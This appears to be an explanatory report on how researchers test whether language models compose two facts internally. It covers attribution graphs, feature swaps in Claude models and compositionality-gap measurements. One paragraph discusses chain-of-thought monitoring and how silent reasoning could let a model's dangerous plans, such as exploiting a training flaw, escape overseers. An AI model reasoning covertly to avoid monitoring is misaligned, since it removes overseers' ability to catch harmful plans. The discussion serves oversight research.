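# Black-box tests of two-hop reasoning in language models, and what they show about internal fact composition

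## What is a latent two-hop question, and in what ways can a model answer it?

A two-hop question requires two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a person recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Large language models often answer such questions correctly, and they can do so without writing the intermediate answer, here "Texas". If a model works out "Texas" internally and uses it to reach "Austin", researchers call this latent composition. But the answer "Austin" alone does not show that this happened, because the model could have reached it in other ways.

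The example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Using an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others on that prompt, they concluded that the model had both reasoned in two steps and drawn on a memorised completion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so people outside Anthropic can send it questions but cannot inspect its internals. Their only evidence of how it reaches its answers is the answers themselves.

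### The parts of the question

The usual notation treats a relation as a function. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, where the relation takes the subject to the object. With e1 for the entity in the question, e2 for the intermediate answer and e3 for the final one, a two-hop fact has the form

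r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, hence r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

In the Dallas question, r1 is "the state containing" and r2 is "the capital of", so capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin. Dallas (e1) is the subject entity, Texas (e2) the bridge entity and Austin (e3) the answer entity. A function has one value for each input, so this notation fits only relations with a single object, or at least a single best-known one. For example, "the birthplace of the child of X" has no single bridge entity if X has four children.

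The equation defines the right answer, but not how the network reaches it. The network might apply the two relations separately, or it might store "the capital of the state containing" as one combined relation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats which of these happens as an open question.

### Why both lookups must fit into one pass

The models in this report are transformers, a type of neural network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they produce text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Each layer has two components. Attention lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or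 MLP, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from that distribution. Each pass through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token. To produce another, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again.

In the Dallas prompt, the word "capital" comes before "Dallas". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at "capital" can't contain any information about Dallas. The model can therefore combine the two halves of the question only at "Dallas" or at the final "is".

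Chain of thought (CoT), reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, removes most of the difficulty. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" is part of the input to every later pass, where the model can process it from the first layer onward, and only one hop remains. Tests of latent composition therefore require the model to answer immediately (the "no-CoT" condition), so that it must produce at least the first token of "Austin" in a single pass.

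Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that, to answer in a single forward pass, a model must finish the first lookup in an earlier layer than the second. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and earlier work suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. If "Dallas is in Texas" is stored around layer 20 and "the capital of Texas is Austin" around layer 10, Texas becomes available only after the computation has passed the layers that could turn it into Austin. This constraint would not by itself make latent composition rare. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and more than half if the network stores some facts in several places.

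Measurements on open models, whose weights are public, fit this order. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could first read the bridge entity from the vector at the end of the subject ("Imagine") around layer 8 on average, and the answer from the vector at the last position around layer 17. These averages come from questions the model answered correctly. The bridge entity was readable at the subject in only about half of those questions, and the averages don't show how the model answered the rest.

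On four-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found that the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6. An answer that is present before the bridge entity cannot have come from it, unless the reading method missed an earlier trace of the entity. They did not observe this reversed order in two-hop questions, so for the Dallas type, composition still predicts that Texas appears before Austin.

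Research on this question repeatedly uses two methods of looking inside a model. The logit lens, from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), takes the vector at an intermediate layer and converts it into words, a step the model normally applies only after the last layer. If "Texas" ranks high at a middle layer on the Dallas prompt, the bridge entity is present there in some form. Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another, at a chosen layer and position, without changing the prompt. If copying in a vector from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that vector carried enough information to cause the change.

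The lens provides only observational evidence. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a word it displays may play no part in what later layers do, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. Patching tests causes, but a positive result may come from any difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The Dallas and Oakland prompts in the example just given differ in city as well as state, so swapping the whole vector could change the answer through a stored link between Oakland and Sacramento, without involving California. To test the bridge entity, an experimenter has to change the state and hold the city fixed.

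### The routes to "Austin"

In composition through Texas, the route the equation suggests, the network forms a representation of Texas and combines it with the request for a capital to produce Austin. This requires both that the network represent Texas and that the answer depend on that representation. The second condition is easy to forget, but a model might well activate a representation of Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", as one of many things associated with the city, and still get Austin another way.

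A model could answer from a stored association between Dallas and Austin. The two cities presumably appear together in many documents, and a model trained on them may have linked the cities directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a subject–object shortcut. Their example is an unfinished sentence, ending in "the country of", that asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended path goes through 1984, but a model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" can answer correctly without using the year. The link may be a loose association like this one, a memorised sentence, or knowledge of the combined relation, which Biran and colleagues mention as one way a model could skip the bridge entity.

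A model can also guess a frequent answer from the wording of the relation alone, whatever the subject. The same paper on shortcuts calls this the relation–object shortcut. After "the country of", for example, "United States" is a good guess. "The capital of the state containing" has few possible answers, so a model that favours Austin can be right about Dallas without using the word "Dallas". As with the stored association, part of the question is enough to produce the answer, which is how Yang, Kassner and colleagues recognise a shortcut.

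A model may also use more than one route. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a language model to add up the results of several pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning, so they looked for a two-hop pathway even where another pathway mainly determined the output. Asking whether a model composes facts is therefore ambiguous. It can mean asking whether a route through Texas exists, or whether the answer would change without that route. The route can exist even if removing it would leave the answer unchanged.

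A correct answer alone gives hardly any reason to prefer one of these explanations to another, because composition, the association and a lucky guess would all produce "Austin". Asking the single questions too helps somewhat. If the model cannot say which state contains Dallas, composition becomes an unlikely explanation. If it can answer both single questions, it has the facts it needs for composition, but it may still have used the association to answer the two-hop question.

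Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because two different failures look the same from outside. The model may lack one of the facts, so researchers measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts. Or the model may find the bridge entity in the first hop but make no use of it in the higher layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this second failure as frequent in its review of earlier internal analyses.

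### Black-box and white-box tests

The distinction between testing a system from outside and from inside comes from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds everything inside the system, including the weights (the numbers set in training) and the activations (the vectors computed during a run). The logit lens and activation patching need activations, so researchers can use them on open models, but only Anthropic and those it grants access can use them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

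Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is hard to classify as either black-box or white-box access. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places fine-tuning on custom data at an intermediate, grey-box level. For two-hop questions, it makes more sense to classify it by what the experimenter can see. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API, an interface for programs, accepts training examples and returns a model that the experimenter can query. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on invented facts in this way. They altered the model, but their evidence still consisted of its answers, so in that sense the experiment was a black-box test.

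This option matters because a black-box test can separate the routes only through the choice of questions. The Dallas question can't separate them, since every route leads to the same word. Suppose instead that a model learns by fine-tuning that an invented person, Kevin, has Python as his favourite programming language, and is then asked who created Kevin's favourite language. No document from the original training links this Kevin to Python's creator, so the model has no old association to draw on. It could still guess, so testers must compare its score with what guessing would achieve.

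White-box methods have this problem too. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss circuits in which either of two components is sufficient for the output. Disrupting one component leaves the output unchanged, while restoring one in a run where both are disrupted brings the output back. Two routes to "Austin" would form such a circuit. An experimenter who erased Texas from the network and still got "Austin" could conclude only that composition was unnecessary on this prompt, not that the model never composes.

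### Why the difference matters

Composition matters partly because it lets a model store fewer facts. For a state with a hundred towns, a model that composes needs a hundred facts of the form "this town is in that state" and one fact about the capital. A model that relies on associations needs a separate link from each town to the capital, another from each town to the governor, and so on for everything else one might ask about the state. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues argue that evidence of composition would suggest models can connect the facts they hold and need not store each consequence separately.

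This difference also determines the result of knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose the capital of Texas moved to Houston and an engineer edited that fact. A model that composes facts would then answer the Dallas question with "Houston", but a model that relies on a stored link from Dallas to Austin would still answer "Austin". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports that prominent methods often fail to update the facts that follow from an edited one. In the experiments of *MQuAKE* (2023) on the open model GPT-J, most methods inserted real-world changes almost perfectly, but performance on multi-hop questions that depended on those changes fell well below that of the unedited model. It rose substantially when the edited model could write out its reasoning.

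Later methods do better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a relative gain of 9.4% over the best earlier method on 200 questions with two to four hops, although the score requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. The failures do not prove that models don't compose facts, because an edit may change how a model completes one sentence without changing the form of the fact that a second lookup would use.

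Two-hop questions also matter for oversight, because developers and outside monitors hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought. This works only if the model has to write down the important steps. Balesni and colleagues reason that if a model could not combine even two facts silently, the far longer reasoning behind serious harm might also have to appear in the text. That hope would be weaker if models could reliably combine facts silently. Balesni and colleagues are rightly careful about how far the analogy goes, because a model working out how to exploit a flaw in its training would probably find most of the relevant facts in its context, whereas a question about Dallas requires it to recall both facts from memory.

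## What does the Dallas-to-Texas-to-Austin graph show?

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt contains both a path through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so they concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on this prompt. How much to trust that conclusion depends on how they made the graph and what happened when they altered the model's internal state.

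### The groups of features and their connections

In this work, a feature is an internal quantity that is zero on most text and becomes active when a particular word or idea is involved. Lindsey and colleagues labeled each feature by looking at passages that activated it, then grouped features with related meanings. The "Dallas" and "capital" groups respond to those words in the prompt. The "Texas" group represents the state, which the prompt never names. Two more groups affect the output. The "say a capital" group makes the names of capital cities more likely, and the "say Austin" group makes "Austin" more likely.

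The main lines of influence from the prompt to the answer are these:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

Dallas → say Austin

"Texas" and "say a capital" both promote the answer, partly through the "say Austin" features and partly by acting on the output directly. "Texas" presumably promotes many words connected with the state, such as Houston, and "say a capital" promotes many cities outside Texas, but Austin gets support from both. This still counts as composition because the answer depends on the bridge entity together with the relation, even if no single step looks up "the capital of Texas".

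The direct connections from Dallas to Austin bypass Texas, as a stored association between the two cities would. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths on almost every prompt they examined. On a question about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, the model reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general tendency to name a sport, which the word "sport" triggered.

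### How the graph is made

A single neuron in an MLP usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so a map of neurons would be very hard to read. In the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each feature in the transcoder reads the model's vector at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at any one token.

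Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. In a small 18-layer test model, the version with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was very confident about.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compute the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation on that prompt, and add it back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two networks reach the answer in the same way. They compare the local replacement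 model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so it has a definite size. The connection, or edge, from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the link between them, summed over all the routes that do not pass through another feature. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from Texas, 3 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from Dallas, and that its threshold is 3. The total is 6, so the feature is active, and Texas has supplied a third of its input.

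Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. This can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then make the simple diagram with Dallas, Texas and Austin by sorting the remaining features into groups by hand.

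This sorting involves judgement. For instance, one feature in the Texas group responds to text about Texas law and government. Lindsey and colleagues included it because its connection to law seemed irrelevant on this prompt.

### Suppressing and swapping the features

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting those features to a negative multiple of their original values, then measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. They had finalized the labels and groupings before seeing these results.

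Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, as expected from the graph. The model then named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue the sentence with something other than a capital.

Part of this agreement is automatic. The procedure holds activity before a chosen layer at its altered values, which guarantees that features before that layer respond directly as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. But the output after suppressing "Dallas" cannot distinguish the two routes, because the suppression weakens both the path through Texas and the direct connections to Austin.

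Swapping the middle step is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues first ran the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and obtained a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", as expected if the answer depends on the state. A model that relied only on a stored link from Dallas should still have answered "Austin".

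The experimenters inserted only the California features, not a whole vector from the Oakland prompt, so a stored link between Oakland and Sacramento is unlikely to explain the result.

Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for other places, including some that were not U.S. states. If the model composes the two facts, it should name the capital of whichever place they insert. They could change the output in these cases too, but features for places other than U.S. states sometimes needed a larger injection. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit already active on the prompt.

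The size of the injection matters because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. The California result is convincing because Claude's output changed to the right capital, and disruption alone would not particularly favor Sacramento. However, the California features might raise the probability of "Sacramento" in any context, without a separate step that turns a state into its capital. This alternative is worth considering because the graph shows the Texas features acting partly on the output directly.

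### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The figure doesn't measure how often Claude combines facts, because the prompts included poems and arithmetic as well as factual questions, and a failure may mean only that the method could not expose the mechanism. The researchers present the Dallas case as proof that a mechanism exists in one context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

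Each graph also applies to only one prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns change with the text. The Dallas graph does not directly show how Claude handles a question about El Paso, or even a reworded question about Dallas.

The graph is also incomplete for this one prompt. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to later positions, but not why the model moved it. Error terms have no incoming edges, so whatever reaches the answer through them is unexplained. The simplified diagram omits more, such as a feature Lindsey and colleagues found near the output that makes "Austin" less likely exactly where it is the probable next word. They suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence.

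People outside Anthropic can explore the published graph in an interactive viewer and read the text samples behind its features. But Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the transcoder. Without them, outsiders cannot repeat the California swap, try it at other strengths, train a second transcoder to see whether the same groups of features appear, or count how many other cities give a similar graph. Ameisen and colleagues published the viewer's code and guidance on building transcoders, so researchers can make such graphs for open models, but they cannot use those graphs to verify the one for Haiku.

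### Swaps in newer Claude models

Anthropic returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method and many more questions. The researchers swapped bridge entities in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Several of them had also worked on the Dallas graph, so this is not an independent replication, but the new method does not depend on transcoders or on grouping features by hand.

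They used what they call the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by first estimating how a small change at a middle layer would affect the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. For layer ℓ it computes the matrix

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the model's vector at that layer and the average runs over positions in a thousand text samples. Combining this matrix with the model's usual conversion into words yields one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the internal state along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more disposed to say "spider" now or later.

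Gurnee and colleagues swap two words by measuring how much of the model's internal state lies along each word's direction and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. This changes the state h to h + V(σ(c) − c), where V contains the two directions, c contains the two amounts and σ exchanges them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

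They then ran 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The model's first choice changed to the answer that fit the new entity in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The paper also addresses the objection, left open by the California swap, that the inserted concept might carry the answer with it. If the direction for "ant" contained some "6", swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the numbers. Instead, swaps of the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier in the network at the median. This suggests that the model used the bridge entity before computing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did not compare depths in this way for their swap on the Dallas prompt.

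Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test on 90 two-hop questions that did not use the lens to find the bridge entity. They averaged the model's internal state over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split the resulting vector into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it alone produced the new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they also held the word part at its original value, so that the model could not rebuild it from the remainder. The part of the representation that affects the answer is therefore small and closely tied to words the model could say.

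The swaps also provide evidence about the second lookup. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language or continent, such as "the capital of France is", and replaced the direction for France with another country's. The answer changed to fit the new country in 42 of 48 trials, which suggests that different lookups use the same representation of a country. These prompts involve only one hop because they name France. Corresponding swaps of number words never succeeded at normal strength, so the result does not extend to every kind of entity.

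The success rates of 54% and 70% don't measure the share of questions that Claude answers by composition. The prompts had known bridge entities that each fit into a single token, which suits the lens. A swap can fail because the lens has the wrong direction for an entity, even if the model uses that entity. For example, the lens has no single direction for "Tchaikovsky", which is longer than one token, so Gurnee and colleagues had to build one by another method before a swap to Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. A successful swap shows that the bridge entity can determine the answer, but something else may also have contributed to the original answer.

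Anthropic's team released the lens's code and prompts, and *J-Space*, an explanatory post on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Outsiders still cannot reproduce the swaps on Claude itself or the Dallas graph.

### Three claims about Texas

The claim that Claude answers the Dallas question by way of Texas implies that Claude represents Texas, that this representation affects the answer, and that the path through Texas is the main route to the answer. The published evidence supports the first two points on this prompt but does not establish the third.

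The evidence that the model represents Texas internally is that features that respond to text about Texas are active on this prompt, which does not name the state. Swapping in California changed the answer while the city in the prompt stayed the same, which shows that the Texas features are more than a by-product of reading "Dallas". The newer swaps make it more plausible that Claude models use bridge entities on many questions, though they were done on different models from the one in the Dallas study.

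Neither suppressing Texas nor swapping it for California measures how much Texas contributes at its normal strength, so neither shows whether Texas is the main route. In the invented example from earlier, the "say Austin" feature receives 6 units, 2 of them from Texas, and has a threshold of 3. Removing Texas would leave 4 units, and the feature would stay on. Setting Texas to the negative of its usual value would make it contribute −2, which would lower the total to 2 and switch the feature off. Texas would then look indispensable even though the model could have answered without it. The California swap has the same weakness because it also suppresses Texas, while adding a competing state.

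Comparing the graph's edges can't easily settle the matter either. Lindsey and colleagues report direct connections from Dallas to Austin without saying what share of the answer they account for. Cross-layer transcoders also make long-range connections more prominent, because one feature can write to many later layers. A direct edge may therefore represent computation that Claude performs over several layers, and some of that computation might involve Texas in a form that the transcoder missed.

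Gurnee and colleagues come closer to testing necessity in an experiment on Sonnet 4.5. At each position, over a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions, sparing those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero. If stored associations had been enough, many correct answers should have survived. But the removal also lowered the model's score on TriviaQA to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so it may have damaged the recall of facts in general, including any stored link from the subject of a question to its answer. And because it removed ten directions together, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much the model needed the bridge entity alone.

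## How often do models know both facts but miss the combined answer?

The Dallas graph explains an answer that Claude got right, but much of the research that relies on answers alone began with questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both halves. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) named the share of such failures the "compositionality gap".

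### The compositionality gap

To measure the gap, an experimenter asks a model both single questions and the combined one for each pair of facts, and then computes

gap = (both single answers right, combined answer wrong) / (both single answers right).

Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 1,000 two-hop questions, finds that it knows both facts for 600 of them, and excludes the other 400. If the model answers 360 of the 600 combined questions correctly, it misses 240, so the gap is 240/600 = 40%.

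Press and colleagues measured the gap on a dataset they built, Compositional Celebrities, which has 8,693 questions in 17 categories. They wanted to join facts that a model would know into questions it was unlikely to have seen in training. In 14 categories, the bridge entity is the country where a celebrity was born, and the question asks for something like its calling code, its currency or its name in Japanese. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reuses these questions, counts 117 countries among the bridge entities. In the other three categories, the bridge entity is a year, and the question asks, for example, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.

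The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which dates from 2020. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), larger versions improved faster on single questions than on combined ones, so the gap did not shrink with size. The survey's conclusion that the ability to reason does not depend on a model's size is too strong. If a smaller model knows both facts for 300 questions and answers 180 of the combined ones, its gap is 40%, the same as in the example above, but the larger model in that example answers twice as many combined questions.

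The two gaps also come from different sets of questions. The extra facts a larger model knows are probably more obscure, and may be harder to combine. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues call comparisons across different sets misleading, and compare models only on questions for which every model knows both facts.

In later model families, the gap did shrink as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). In the OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed at larger sizes, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama 3 model did no better than the 70-billion one.

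These percentages don't carry over directly to questions like the one about Dallas. They combine four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two of the tasks join facts about the world. One asks for the capital of the country a park is in, and the other for the birth year of a book's author. The remaining two tasks are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The model also had to infer the link from ten pairs, such as a park followed by a city, rather than answer a full question, so it could miss an answer by inferring the wrong link. The percentages also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Across the full set of 18 tasks, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100%.

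### Immediate answers and written reasoning

Balesni and colleagues open their paper with a different comparison, between a model's accuracy when it must answer at once and its accuracy when it may reason in writing first. For each model, they randomly drew 1,500 of the 71,569 real-world questions in Biran and colleagues' dataset, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5 and included Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model behind the Dallas graph. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought by default, because users cannot always switch it off.

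The model was instructed to give a single noun phrase without any reasoning in the no-CoT condition, and to answer step by step in the CoT condition. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained the reference answer.

Balesni and colleagues counted only questions for which the model got both single facts right. They also removed questions that a model could answer with either the subject entity or the first relation missing. For Dallas, the incomplete versions would be "What is the capital of the state?" and "What is the capital of Dallas?". If the model answered "Austin" to either, they would drop the question. This control filters out lucky guesses and some loose associations. It does not rule out that a model has memorised the answer to the complete question, as the researchers acknowledge, so they went on to test invented facts.

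Models did better with CoT than without it, although the gap may shrink as models grow. Without CoT, many of the models got nothing right in most question categories. With CoT, most models outside the Qwen 2.5 family got some questions right in at least half of the categories.

The size of the difference depends on the questions. On the set that Yang and colleagues filtered more strictly for shortcuts, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly with CoT and 7.6% without it, but the intermediate answer in most of those questions is a year, which is especially hard for models to use without writing it out. Newer models do better without CoT. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports 60% for Gemini 3 Pro on another set of two-hop questions, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

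### What success with CoT establishes

Suppose a model misses the Dallas question when it has to answer immediately, but gets it right after writing "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". The written answer shows that the model could recall both facts and understood the question well enough to do so in the right order. Without CoT, then, it must have failed to combine the facts within a single pass.

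The failure could still occur at several points. With CoT, the model can answer the first half of the question in a plain sentence, "Dallas is in Texas", which probably resembles many sentences in its training data. Without CoT, it has to get from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas while processing a longer question. Under these conditions it might fail to recall Texas, or recall it but not use it, and the comparison does not show which failure occurred.

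In a control experiment for *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off in recent open models and supplied the facts in the prompt, with an invented name for every entity and sixteen decoy chains of facts mixed in. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all answered 100% of the two-hop questions correctly. When the same models had to recall real facts from memory, they answered only 37–64% correctly, although they knew every fact involved.

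These models can therefore follow two links in a single pass and handle the format of a two-hop question. They have trouble when both links must come from memory. The ordering constraint on stored facts could explain this, since attention can pick up a fact in the prompt at many layers, whereas a fact in the weights may be usable at only a few. The experiment did not test that explanation.

### Facts that a model knows only in some wordings

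Measuring the gap assumes that one correct answer shows that the model knows the fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that one answer often isn't enough, because a model may answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly. They count a combined question only if the model gets each individual fact right consistently across several paraphrases, and also answers each sub-question in isolation.

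In their tests of open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the paraphrase requirement removed 15–44% of the questions that the usual check would have let through. It lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In the example of 600 questions, suppose 120 depend on a fact the model doesn't know reliably, and the model misses 80 of those. Removing all 120 leaves 480 questions, of which the model misses 160, so the failure rate falls from 40% to 33%.

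Inconsistent recall of single facts explains only part of the failures. Three of the models were almost equally consistent on single facts, at 88–90%, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that joined two facts. Each failure rate is based on only 17 to 25 questions, but the spread is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the models could use chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, they correctly answered 70–75% of the questions that still counted as failures after the stricter check, so most of those failures came from having to answer without working through the steps.

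Yu and colleagues tested facts about dates, with questions such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Neither date supplies the subject of the other fact, so these are not two-hop questions in the sense used here, and failure rates on two-hop questions may differ. The objection to relying on one wording still applies to the compositionality gap, which uses the same kind of check.

### Rewording the combined question

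The wording of the combined question can also cause errors. People often write about the country where *Hamlet* takes place and about the capital of Denmark, but they seldom ask for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place. A model may fail on this unusual phrase even if it could combine the same facts in a more familiar sentence.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions written for the study. The models answered nearly all the single-fact questions but only about half of the combined ones. Rewording alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the combined questions from 12 to 14 out of 20. Since this model knew all the individual facts, its gap fell from 40% to 30%.

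A model can be sensitive to wording even when its score stays the same. Gemma-3-1B also knew all the single facts, and it answered 11 of the 20 combined questions in each of the two wordings. But only 9 of those questions worked in both wordings. Two more worked only in the first, and another two only in the second. The model's gap is 45% with either wording alone, 35% if a correct answer in either wording is enough, and 55% if it has to be correct in both. Twenty questions are too few to estimate how large this effect is in general, but they show that a gap measured with a single template depends partly on the template.

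When the models answered wrongly in this experiment, they typically gave the bridge entity itself, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The model could have completed the first hop and stopped, or it could associate *Hamlet* with Denmark so strongly that it gives that answer whatever the question asks. The error alone therefore does not prove that the model started to combine the two facts.

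### Right answers that need no composition

Shaky facts and awkward wording make the measured gap larger than failures to combine facts would alone, while shortcuts make it smaller. Suppose the model in the example answers 200 of its 360 correct combined questions from stored associations between subject and answer. Removing those 200 leaves 400 questions, of which the model answers 160 correctly, so the gap rises from 40% to 60%. Because the errors have opposite effects, the measured gap could be higher or lower than the share of questions on which composition fails.

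The same problem affects comparisons between models. A larger model might have a smaller gap because it composes better, or because it has memorised more pairs of subjects and answers. Either could explain the improvement from 72% to 39% in the Llama 3 family.

Compositional Celebrities was particularly exposed to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document for 85% of the questions. The figure was 100% for questions about capital cities, which are the most similar to the Dallas question.

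## How can a model answer correctly without combining the facts?

Documents that mention a celebrity and the answer together are one source of shortcuts, but there are others. Researchers need to know all of them to write questions that a model can't answer with shortcuts.

### Kinds of shortcut

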